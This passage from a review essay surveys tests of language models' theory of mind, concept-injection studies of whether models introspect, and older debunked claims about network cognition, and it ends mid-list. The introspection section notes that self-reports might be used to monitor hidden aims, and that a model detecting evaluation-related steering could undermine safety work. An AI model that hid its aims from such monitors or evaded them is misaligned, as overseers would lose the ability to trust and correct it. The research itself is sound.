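A model could pass all of these tests in several ways. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) urged researchers to test simpler explanations, such as associative learning, as animal researchers do.

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked for the mechanism inside two open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it. They used three kinds of prompt to distinguish between three possibilities: memorised stories or story structures, machinery specialised for beliefs, and a general way of keeping track of changes.

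- **Belief.** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. The owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it? In the matched version, she sees it move.
- **Photograph.** Someone photographs the truck either before or after it moves. Where does the photograph show it?
- **Code.** A short Python program makes a list b from a list a, then changes an item in a. If b is a copy, it keeps the old item. If b is only a second name for a, it changes too. What is the item in b?

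In each case, something may be out of date, but only the first involves a mind.

The experiment tested attention heads, the transformer components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. Qwen has 1,920 of them. Sahin and colleagues ran the model on one prompt, saved the output of a single head at the last position, and inserted it at the same place while the model processed a matched prompt. They measured how much this changed the model's relative scores for the two possible answers.

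If the two stories are carefully matched, this causal intervention can distinguish a head that carries the answer from one that carries a mismatch. Suppose that Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane in the first story, and watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue in the second. The answer is Elm Avenue both times. If a head carries only the answer, inserting its output from the first story into the second should change nothing. But if the head signals that Alice's belief is out of date, the same insertion should push the model towards the truck's old location in the second story, Juniper Lane.

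In Qwen, the heads with this effect were mostly in layers 29–35, while the important heads for pairs of stories in which only the answer differed were mostly in layers 36–46. Across all heads, the two patterns of effects correlated at only 0.21. When both the answer and the mismatch differed, the sum of the two patterns correlated with the heads' effects at 0.98, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for either pattern alone. In Gemma, the correlation for the sum was 0.99. Sahin and colleagues conclude that one group of heads detects that a representation no longer matches the world, and a later group retrieves the answer.

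The same heads were important for photographs and code. The table gives the correlations between their effects in Qwen.

| Kinds of prompt compared | When only the mismatch differs | When only the answer differs |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Belief and code | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.72 |

A correlation could arise even if the same heads performed different functions in each task, so Sahin and colleagues also tried steering. For 22 of Qwen's mismatch heads, they calculated the average difference in output between prompts with and without a mismatch, and added it while the model answered a question about belief. They measured the change in logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. A shift of 1 multiplies the odds between two answers by about 2.7.

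Relative to a random change of the same size, the difference taken from belief stories moved the model 20.9 logits towards the wrong answer, the one from photographs 23.2, and the one from code 15.6. Giving the heads each other's differences had almost no effect. So information about an outdated photograph or an outdated Python list can make the model misjudge what Alice believes.

Steering between tasks in the other directions worked less well. On photograph prompts, the difference computed from belief stories had 68% of the effect of the one computed from photographs, and the difference computed from code had only 23%. On code prompts, the differences from the other two tasks had 36% and 39% of the effect of code's own. The tasks therefore share only part of the mechanism.

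The link between the two groups of heads is also incomplete. In false-belief stories, the retrieval heads attend mostly to the old location. Removing the mismatch signal just before the retrieval heads made them attend more to the new location, as predicted, but the model still answered correctly 94% of the time, down from 97%. Adding the signal to true-belief stories lowered accuracy more, from 93% to 64%, whereas a random change lowered it to 86%. Other routes through the network must also affect the answer.

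The stories also had a confound. The outdated location always came first in the text, so the heads might have been tracking position. Sahin and colleagues tested this with programs that put the correct answer at the same position in both versions, and the effects stayed at about 89–99% of their usual size. This rules out absolute position as the explanation, but the old value still came before the new one in every program, so the signal might be closer to "use the earlier value" than to "this is out of date".

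### What each side can still claim

It is hard to see how a memorised story about Sally or a bag of popcorn could explain why the model uses the same attention heads for a question about a Python list. Sahin and colleagues accept that a very abstract template might explain it. The template would have to cover anything with an old value, a change, and something that may or may not have registered the change. A template that general is close to the rule the task was meant to test, so it might not be a shortcut.

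The results also don't support the idea that the models have machinery specific to reasoning about minds. In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, and many researchers take this as evidence of a specialised system. Sahin and colleagues found nothing equivalent in the models, though they note that belief-specific circuits could exist in parts that their method didn't pick out.

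Supporters of Kosinski can say that at least two models solve new false-belief stories by detecting whether a character's information is out of date. This is a large part of what the task requires, and using the same mechanism for photographs doesn't make the answers about beliefs any less correct. They can also point to GPT-5's success at planning. But they can't infer a broad understanding of other people from a false-belief score. A mechanism that detects outdated information should help with misunderstandings and secrets, but there is no reason to expect it to help with working out what someone wants.

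Sceptics can still point to the transparent containers, which even reasoning models as recent as GPT-5 had trouble with. Ullman's more general argument, that a test may be valid for children but not for machines, has not been refuted either. But the claim that models merely repeat familiar stories no longer fits the evidence for the two models that Sahin and colleagues examined.

Those models are small by current standards, and the experiments used only three story templates, each with a single change and no beliefs about beliefs. None of the studies here tested the leading models of late 2026. A useful next experiment would repeat the head-swapping with transparent containers. If the mismatch heads still signal an outdated belief when the character can see the object, the model goes wrong in working out what the character knows. If they don't, the model must go wrong later, when it retrieves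 the answer.

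## Models' reports on their own internal states as a worked case

Researchers still disagree about whether language models can detect and report some of their own internal states. The question matters for safety because developers could use such reports to monitor models, for example by asking about hidden aims or deceptive reasoning. Reports that sounded sincere but were unreliable would give false assurance.

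Talking to a model can't show whether its reports about its internal states are accurate. Its training data contain many descriptions of people examining their own thoughts, so the model can produce a convincing description whether or not it matches anything inside the network. An evaluator has to know what state the model is in before judging its report.

### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got round this problem by putting a known state into the model. The paper, which Anthropic first published in 2025, calls the method concept injection:

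1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about oceans" and record its activations at one layer. Subtract the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The result is a vector, or list of numbers, that stands for the concept "oceans".
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials.
3. Add the vector at that layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer, so that new activations = old activations + strength × vector.
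4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and said the model had detected something before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model can also notice something odd by reading its own output. In one trial, a model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and then changed its answer.

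With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Other Claude models mostly did worse. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials, so the true rate of such claims could still be up to about 3%. Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and at that size Opus 4.1 reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials.

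Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied having any injected thought and added that the ocean was calm. The explanation in the prompt helped a lot. When the prompt asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's response and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but it did so less often if Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" into its activations before the forced word. Injecting an unrelated vector had less effect, and injecting the "bread" vector after the forced word did not have this effect. So whether the model calls the word an accident seems to depend partly on its earlier activations, not only on whether the word suits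 the conversation.

Lindsey concludes that the models have a limited and very unreliable "introspective awareness". The definition requires that the report be accurate, that the state cause the report, and that the model not infer the state from its own output. It also requires that the model represent the state as one of its own states, instead of just turning an impulse to say "love" into the word "love". Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for this last requirement, and much of the later dispute is about it.

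### A general push towards "yes"

An injected vector might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. The control is to inject the same vectors and ask unrelated questions whose answer is "no". Lindsey did this with Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) ran a more sensitive version of the test on Llama 3.1 8B, measuring the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" instead of counting answers. Without an injection, the model favoured "no" on the detection question by 3.96 logits. A strong injection at the earliest layer shifted this difference 3.19 logits towards "yes". The same injection caused a shift of 3.22 logits on questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed on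 average by 0.01 logits, so a general push towards "yes" explains the whole effect in this model.

Counting answers could easily miss such a shift. A shift of 3.19 logits raises the chance of "yes" on the detection question from about 2% to 32%, if the model picks between the two words according to their probabilities. But if the model favours "no" by 12 logits on the question about breathing underwater, a shift of 3 logits would leave the chance of "yes" at about 1 in 8,000. Lindsey's control therefore rules out a strong tendency to say "yes" to everything, but not an equal shift in logits across all questions. Hahami and colleagues suggest that either introspection needs a larger model or the original control was too weak.

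The researchers also designed tasks that a push towards "yes" can't solve. In one, the model saw ten numbered sentences and had to say which one contained the injected thought. They moved the injection through all ten positions in each list, so the model couldn't work out the answer from the wording or the position. Llama was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on both tasks fell to chance when the researchers injected the vector in later layers instead of early ones.

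Hahami and colleagues call this partial introspection but attribute it to ordinary mechanisms. In a version with five sentences, every attention head in the layer after the injection increased its attention to the altered sentence more than to any other. The model may have just named the sentence that stood out. An evaluator could test this by asking a different question about the same list, such as which sentence is most important. If the model still chose the altered one, its answer to the original question would be poor evidence that it had recognised an injection.

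A bias towards "yes" could also be limited to questions that resemble the detection question. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this with Qwen3-235B, one of two large open models they studied. Qwen showed little bias on simple factual questions. But when they asked whether a researcher had injected a thought into *another* model, it said "yes" at many layers as often as when they asked about Qwen itself.

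Lederman and Mahowald then concentrated on layers where Qwen claimed detection more often for itself than for another model. Even at one of these layers, it said "yes" in 29% of coherent answers when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often to the real detection question than to any of these, so part of the effect remains after this control. In an earlier version of the paper, they interpreted the question about another model differently, and they now call that analysis incomplete.

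### The injected concept leaking into the answer

Adding a vector for "bread" to a model's activations makes the model more likely to write "bread", whether or not it has detected anything. Naming the right concept is therefore weak evidence of introspection. The vector might even make the model more likely to claim a detection, because that claim leads to mentioning bread. To test this, Lindsey told Opus 4.1 to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread without claiming a detection. The success rate was still 18%.

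Lederman and Mahowald measured detection separately from naming by injecting 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, 54% of Qwen's coherent answers claimed detection, but only 14% named the right concept. For Llama, the figures were 32% and 13%. When nothing was injected, no answers claimed detection in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant, concrete words, and had no clear connection to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is.

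Wrong guesses alone don't establish this. A model might have access to some concepts and say "apple" for the rest. But three further results make the conclusion more convincing:

- Stopping the injection before Qwen began its answer barely changed how often it claimed detection. At later layers, it mentioned the right concept much less often.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers. Right ones took longer, about 15 words for one injection layer and 43 for another, as if the vector needed time to pull the answer away from "apple".
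- Putting the concept word into the conversation beforehand raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) found better evidence that some information about the concept remains available. They injected the vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, and removed the vector before asking the question. The text of that first part was fixed, so the model had no odd output to read, and the vector was no longer pushing its answer directly towards the concept.

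They then gave it a numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one, shuffling the list between trials. A vector for "death" makes the word "death" more likely, but there is no reason for it to make "7" more likely. Under the best prompt, the choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17, which is equivalent to narrowing nine equally likely concepts down to about three. The model identified "programming" almost every time it was injected and "death" 89% of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

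The researchers read these choices from a layer near the end of the network, by converting its output into predicted words, rather than from the model's final answers. The signal was weaker in the last few layers. So the experiment shows that the model had the information, but not that the model would report it.

Detection depended heavily on the prompt. With a plain description of the experiment, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how a model might access its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. Prompts that wrongly said the researchers had retrained the model's weights worked about as well as accurate ones, so the model apparently couldn't identify what had been done to it. Answers to some factual questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have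 eyelids, also shifted substantially towards "yes".

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the shuffled list doesn't rule out every simpler explanation. A trace of "death" could remain in the stored activations and make that item stand out, without the model recognising it as an injected thought. Identification was most accurate under a prompt where detection was at chance. Across all 24 prompts, identification accuracy tended to be higher where detection accuracy was higher in this model, but the researchers found no significant correlation in two larger models.

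### Detecting any oddity

A model could pass the detection test by answering "yes" whenever anything seems abnormal. In the original experiment, this rule gives the right answer on trials with and without an injection, because the injection is the only abnormality.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added conflict items for this rule. They left the activations unchanged and put sentences such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi" into the prompt, then compared these trials with injection trials and ordinary controls.

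When the only possible answers were "injected" and "not injected", Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B showed much the same pattern as Claude had. They also often reported an injected thought when only the text was odd. That isn't clearly a mistake, because the models had no other way to report that someone had manipulated them.

Adding a third answer, for manipulation of the prompt, makes the test fairer. Llama was close to chance and mostly answered "injected". Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen 2.5 72B, which had almost never reported an injection when given two options, also failed to distinguish the two manipulations. Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the original test may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularities.

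The failures are harder to interpret than the successes. Some models simply preferred one answer, and results varied a lot with the concept and the wording of the prompt. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that some text probably produces nearly the same activations as an injection, in which case no model could reliably distinguish the two.

Their result may not carry over to Claude either. Llama 70B did best with injections at layer 2 of 80, while Opus 4.1 did best with injections two thirds of the way through its layers, so the two models may not be doing the same thing. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on Claude because people outside Anthropic can't alter its activations.

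### Privileged access

Singh and colleagues also examined a task that Li Ji-An and colleagues introduced in 2025. The experimenter picks a direction in a model's activations, measures the activations each sentence produces along that direction, and labels the sentence "high" or "low" accordingly. The model sees some labelled sentences and has to label a new one. Ji-An and colleagues took success as evidence that a model can monitor its own activations.

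The text might give the labels away, however. One direction came from a probe for whether a sentence described something unethical, so a model could do well by judging the ethics of each sentence. A test of introspection needs labels that require privileged access, meaning that they depend on something about the model's internal states that nobody could recover from the input alone. Singh and colleagues write the input as t, the model's activations as h(t) and the label as y(t), and require that

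I(t; y(t)) is low and I(h(t); y(t)) is high.

Here *I* denotes mutual information, the number of bits one variable reveals about another. Concept injection meets the condition automatically. If a coin toss decides whether to inject a vector, the text carries no information about the result, while the altered activations can carry up to one bit.

The condition is harder to apply to the labelling task. The network computes its activations from the text, so anyone with a copy of the network could work out every label. If we read the condition literally, the two quantities are then equal and it can never hold. It makes sense only if "low" means low for an observer who can read the text but can't run the network.

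Singh and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers on the network's representations of the words before any layer had processed them in context. For labels based on the activations' main directions of variation, these classifiers did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, given the same number of examples. For the ethics labels, they instead shuffled the ethical judgements before training the probe, so that its direction no longer had an obvious meaning. Both models' accuracy then fell close to that of always giving the most common label.

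Input-only classifiers also did well on a related task from 2026. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had models predict how strongly their own activations favoured a known fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and the false answer "Rome", scored 50% and 57% respectively. It had 450 training examples while the models had only 30, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

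Like the results from hypothesis-only classifiers for sentence pairs, these results show that cues were available but don't show that the models used them. The shuffled labels are better evidence that the models used the cues, but the shuffling may also have made the task harder. According to Hahami and colleagues, Ji-An's group had already found that success depends on how interpretable a direction is and how much the activations vary along it. A model could have access to its meaningful states and still fail on an arbitrary one.

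Singh and colleagues don't think privileged access would be enough for introspection. A model that judges whether a film review is positive also gets its answer from its own activations, and nobody calls that introspection. They reserve the word for a second-order process, in which one computation takes a representation of another as its input. They see this as a problem of construct validity that behavioural tests alone can't solve, because it concerns how the model produces its answer.

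### A circuit for detection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for that process inside the network. Lindsey is one of the authors. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts, and used a tool that breaks each layer's activity into many simpler features. Two groups of features seem to matter:

- Gates are active when nothing is injected, and push the answer towards "no".
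- Evidence carriers become more active as an injection gets stronger, and suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and different concepts activate different ones.

Causal interventions support this account. When the researchers returned the top 200 gates to the activity they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they injected nothing but gave gates the activity they have during an injection, the model claimed to detect one up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. Naming the concept depended mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald.

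Macar and colleagues also argue that injected vectors don't simply push the model towards answering "yes". If detection depended on a single direction that favours "yes", a vector and its opposite couldn't both trigger it. They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected the resulting vector and, separately, its opposite. Both triggered detection for 23.3% of pairs.

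Training after the initial word-prediction stage seems to create the ability to detect injections. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released several intermediate versions, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Training may also hide part of the model's ability to detect injected concepts. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests raised detection at a lower injection strength from 10.8% to 63.8%. It also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. In another experiment, the researchers trained a single vector, added it permanently and tested the model on concepts not used in training. Detection rose by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms.

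Singh and colleagues regard this as an important first step but say it leaves the main question open. The circuit detects a disturbance, and odd text might cause the same kind of disturbance. They also think the large gains from one added vector show how much the reports depend on how readily the model says "yes". Many of the gates respond to negative answers in general, which raises a similar question. The experiment with opposite vectors rules out a single "yes" direction, but any large disturbance might still weaken a default "no".

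A useful next experiment would be to record the gates and evidence carriers while Gemma reads sentences such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi". If they responded as they do to an injected vector, the circuit would be a general detector of oddities. A response only to the vector would greatly strengthen the case for introspection, although Singh and colleagues would still want evidence that the circuit represents the model's own processing.

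### Claims that have survived

| Claim | Models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports injections more often than a general push towards "yes" would predict | Claude Opus 4.1, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B at some layers | Fairly good, but the controls for Claude counted only answers |
| The same, for yes-or-no questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Against |
| The model can locate an injection | Llama 3.1 8B | Strong for early layers |
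| The model's activations keep information about which concept was injected | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Strong for some concepts |
| The model detects the concept itself and not just a disturbance | Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B | Mostly against |
| The model can tell altered activations from odd text | Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 72B | Against, in one study |
| The model has a second-order process that monitors its own states | Any of these | Unresolved |

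These models date from 2025 or earlier, and a model of late 2026 would need its own tests. The strongest claim in the table is also much narrower than what monitoring would require. Suppose a researcher injects a concept on half of all trials, and a model reports 20% of the injections and never gives a false alarm. A report then proves that there was an injection, but the absence of a report lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

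The experiments also concern vectors that researchers added. A hidden aim that developed during training may not disturb the network in a way this kind of detection would pick up. A model's ability to detect injected vectors could even make some safety work harder. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that researchers have proposed altering activations to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested, and a model might detect those alterations too.

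## How earlier claims have fared and what to presume about a new one

The claim that language models can introspect narrowed within about a year, and many other claims have narrowed in the same way. Researchers report that a system has an abstract capacity, and someone suspects a confound. A targeted test then separates the two explanations, and a narrower claim remains.

### English questions and the words "who is"

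English speakers turn "The man who is smoking is crazy" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front: "Is the man who is smoking crazy?" A child who had learned to move the first "is" would ask "Is the man who smoking is crazy?" Children don't make this mistake, although they rarely hear sentences that would rule out that simpler rule. Chomsky concluded that part of their knowledge of sentence structure must be innate.

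Lewis and Elman's *A Connectionist Investigation of Linguistic Arguments from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2001) challenged this using a small network that predicts each next word in a sentence. They trained it on artificial sentences with roughly the mix of types found in speech to children. Clauses such as "who is smiling" appeared, but never in the subject of a question. After "Is the boy who", the network predicted "is" and never a word like "smoking".

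In 2005 Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen got a similar result by training a much simpler model on real speech to children. The model tracks only how often words occur and which word follows which. In 96 of 100 pairs of questions, one grammatical and one not, it scored the grammatical one higher. Its training text contained no questions of this type.

Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment, got 87%, and worked out why the model succeeded. The model scores a sentence by multiplying the estimated probabilities of its word pairs. "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and its ungrammatical version each have only three pairs that the other lacks. The table gives the estimates, multiplied by 100,000.

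| Version | Word pairs that differ |
|---|---|
| Grammatical | who is (134.84), is crying (0.04), crying hurt (0.03) |
| Ungrammatical | who crying (0.04), crying is (7.18), is hurt (0.03) |

The small values cancel, so the grammatical version is about 19 times as probable (134.84/7.18). Only "who is" had occurred in the training text, so the model scored the other pairs by how common the second word was. Without those occurrences, "who is" would also have scored 7.18, and the two versions would have tied.

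Every grammatical test question contained "who is" or "that is", and these pairs accounted for 80 of the 87 successes. In the training text, the pairs came from sentences like "Who is in there?" and "That is a rose", never from a clause describing a noun. The model benefited because English happens to use "who" and "that" both in such sentences and to introduce clauses that describe nouns. Kam and colleagues then removed this overlap or changed the type of question.

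| Test | Right | Wrong | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type of question | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| "Who" and "that" marked as different words when they introduce a clause | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| "The" used to introduce the clause | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Dutch questions | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

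The result for the wagon question is better than it looks, because the model was right more than twice as often as it was wrong. Still, the table contains no evidence of a general rule for forming questions.

Kam and colleagues tested only the word-pair model. They noted that researchers had tested networks only on the original type of question, which left the networks' broader ability unproven but not refuted. Word pairs alone can't easily explain why Lewis and Elman's network predicted an adjective after "Is the boy who is smoking", since no adjective had followed "smoking" in training.

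Much larger models now do well on English questions. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) tested three types of question, along with other constructions that children learn from little direct evidence. GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every type of question. GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on 40 gigabytes of text, averaged 78.7% on the questions. Small transformers trained on 10 to 100 million words, roughly what a child or young adolescent hears, scored 52–61%, where guessing would give 50%. A model that only counts runs of up to five words scored 47–61%, so the small transformers may also have been relying on local cues. The claim that language models can learn the structure of English questions has held up, but they have not yet been shown to learn it from as little language as a child hears.

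Small networks may also learn grammatical structure in a form tied to particular words. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, 2026) trained networks on one language and then on English, and tested whether they made a verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun. Only the first language included sentences that distinguish these rules. When that language was German, including such sentences raised the English score from 52.8% to 54.5%. When it was English with different internal codes for the words, the rule did not transfer.

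### Raven-style puzzles

Raven's matrices are a common intelligence test in which the solver sees a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing and picks the figure that completes the pattern. In 2019, Chi Zhang and colleagues released RAVEN, a dataset of computer-generated puzzles of this type, each with eight answer options. Networks soon did well on it.

The program made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer. Suppose the right answer is a large black triangle, and each of the seven wrong options changes its shape, size or colour. If the program spreads the changes evenly, at least five of the eight options are triangles, at least five are large and at least five are black. A solver can choose the most common value of each attribute and find the answer without looking at the grid.

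In 2020, Sheng Hu and colleagues showed that a network given only the answer options did far better than the 12.5% expected from guessing. They repaired the dataset by making the eight options every combination of two values for each of three attributes, so that each value appears in exactly four options. The network that saw only the options then fell to about chance, and several ordinary networks lost much of their accuracy. Later networks solved most of the repaired puzzles. The original scores were therefore poor evidence of reasoning, but the flaw in the dataset gave no reason to think that networks can't learn the rules.

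### The cases together

| Claim | Rival explanation | Deciding test | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans can do arithmetic | Watches the questioner's head | Questioner ignorant or out of sight | Refuted |
| Infants prefer helpers | Like bouncing | Bouncing and gaze varied separately | Hill result not replicated; wider claim open |
| A word-pair model learns English questions | "Who is" and "that is" | Other types of question | Refuted as a general rule; GPT-5.4 succeeds |
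| Networks solve Raven-style puzzles | Options reveal the answer | Options shown alone | Early scores discredited; later networks succeed |
| BERT draws inferences between sentences | Word overlap | Conflict items (HANS) | Refuted for its usual training |
| BERT follows arguments | Words such as "not" | Cues balanced | Refuted |
| Models of 2024–2026 draw inferences | Cues or memorised items | New items with and without cues | Partly survived: they use cues but don't need them |
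| Models of 2025 read medical images | Wording of the questions | Images removed | Scores overstate the ability; images still help |
| A network detects pneumonia | Recognises the hospital | Scans from elsewhere; training mix varied | Partly survived |
| Image networks recognise shapes | Texture | Shape and texture set against each other, or weakened | Partly survived |
| Centaur simulates people | Extends earlier choices | Task details removed | Disputed |
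| Language models solve school mathematics | Memorised problems | New problems | Survived for leading models |
| Language models reason about causes | Patterns in generated questions | Simple classifier | Test discredited; capacity open |
| GPT-3 and GPT-4 draw analogies | Familiar alphabet | Scrambled alphabets | Fragile in both; GPT-5.4 succeeds |
| Reasoning models of 2025 can't reason | Output limits, impossible puzzles | Retests without these | Narrowed to long procedures |
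| o3 grasps the ideas in grid puzzles | Accidental regularities | Model states its rule | Partly survived |
| Language models can add | Many partial rules | Activations swapped | Partial rules suffice for short sums |
| A network tracks an Othello board | Memorised games | Internal board edited | Survived |
| Networks learn a map of Manhattan | Likely turns only | Detours; internal position edited | Survived for one of three |
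| Language models only repeat surface patterns | They can apply stated rules | Invented languages | Refuted as a universal claim |
| Language models track false beliefs | Familiar stories | Transparent containers; components swapped | Partly survived |
| Language models introspect | A push towards "yes"; any oddity | Unrelated questions; odd text | Narrowed to detecting disturbances |
| OpenAI's models can prove new theorems | Recall | A conjecture nobody had proved | Survived |

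Most of these claims were partly right but too broad as first stated. The two that said networks lacked a capacity were also too broad.

The table is not a reliable guide to how often new claims fail, because researchers test claims they already doubt, and a discovered shortcut makes a better paper than a failed search for one. Suppose critics examine 100 claims, of which 30 are wrong. If they publish 90% of their debunkings but only 20% of their confirmations, the literature will contain 27 debunkings and 14 confirmations, and a reader would think about two thirds of the claims were wrong. Selection also works in the other direction, since companies have reason to publicise successes and omit failed demonstrations.

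Many of the debunked claims also concern models nobody would now choose for the task. The record is more useful as a guide to where tests go wrong. Answer options, question wording and generated datasets have repeatedly caused problems, so evaluators have good reason to check them whichever model they are testing.

### Morgan's canon

Researchers who study animals have argued for over a century about what to presume before such checks are complete. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. A dog that opens a gate by lifting the latch with its nose may understand latches, or it may have found the movement by trial and error. Under Morgan's rule, now called Morgan's canon, we should presume trial and error.

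Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, separates four versions of the rule:

- Never explain animal behaviour by mental states.
- Accept the lower explanation whenever the data fit both.
- Don't accept the higher explanation until the lower ones have been eliminated.
- Remember that people have often jumped to the higher explanation.

A complete ban presupposes an answer to the question researchers are trying to settle. Accepting the lower explanation by default is also hard to defend, because data that fit both explanations give no reason to pick either, and a researcher can stay undecided. Fitzpatrick argues that attributing too little is an error just as attributing too much is, and defaulting to the lower explanation makes that error more likely.

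Simplicity, which defenders of the lower explanation often cite, can be measured in several ways. If people and chimpanzees behave alike, a shared mechanism inherited from a common ancestor requires fewer evolutionary changes than two separate ones. Explaining an animal's behaviour by trial and error may also require more assumptions about its past experience. Memorisation, a lower explanation of a model's success, likewise requires the relevant items to have been in the training data.

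A better defence is that lower processes are more common and therefore more likely in advance. Fitzpatrick accepts such arguments when there is independent evidence for them, such as a fruit fly's tiny brain. Training experiments provide some evidence of this kind for neural networks, by showing that they often learn an easily available cue before the intended rule. This justifies suspicion when a test contains such a cue, but it gives little reason to doubt a success when a careful search has found none.

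Waiting until every lower explanation has been eliminated sets an impossible standard, since someone can always think of another. It also allows a shortcut to be accepted as the explanation without the same evidence. Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with "evidentialism", under which researchers follow the evidence without a default. Dacey, in *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, also prefers this to choosing a new default for each case. Voudouris (2026), in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, keeps a role for simplicity in thinking up explanations but not in choosing between them. Simplicity was useful in this way to Kam and colleagues, because looking for something as simple as a word pair suggested experiments that could have failed.

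Sceptics can demand better evidence without appealing to the canon. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes an argument by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues that the evidence for humanlike object recognition in networks is weak. They want severe tests, meaning tests that a claim would probably fail if it were false. Claims that a network lacks a capacity should meet the same standard.

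### Double standards

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that critics often judge machines against an inflated idea of human performance. His *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* answers the complaints that networks need too much data, fail too easily, can't be understood and exploit rewards instead of solving problems. His draft *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls the underlying bias, which applies to nonhumans generally, "anthropofabulation". He argues that critics have examined machines' scores carefully but have rarely examined the human scores they compare them with.

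People also make errors on HANS and on the altered false-belief stories, which supports his argument. But measuring people properly doesn't always make the model compare better with them, and it didn't in the experiments with scrambled alphabets.

Careless comparisons can also make machines look more capable than they are, as with the radiologists. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can't become impartial by fighting one bias with another. They quote the philosopher Elliott Sober, who wrote that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

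### A rule against counting behaviour

In safety evaluation, the presumption affects whether anyone takes precautions. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, criticises a rule he finds in arguments by the linguist Emily Bender, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and others. The rule is that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect the ability, such as a connection between the system's words and things in the world.

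Let H be the claim that a model has the ability, E its success on a test and A the theoretical feature. Rushing states the rule as four conditions:

1. P(H | E) = P(H), so success alone changes nothing.
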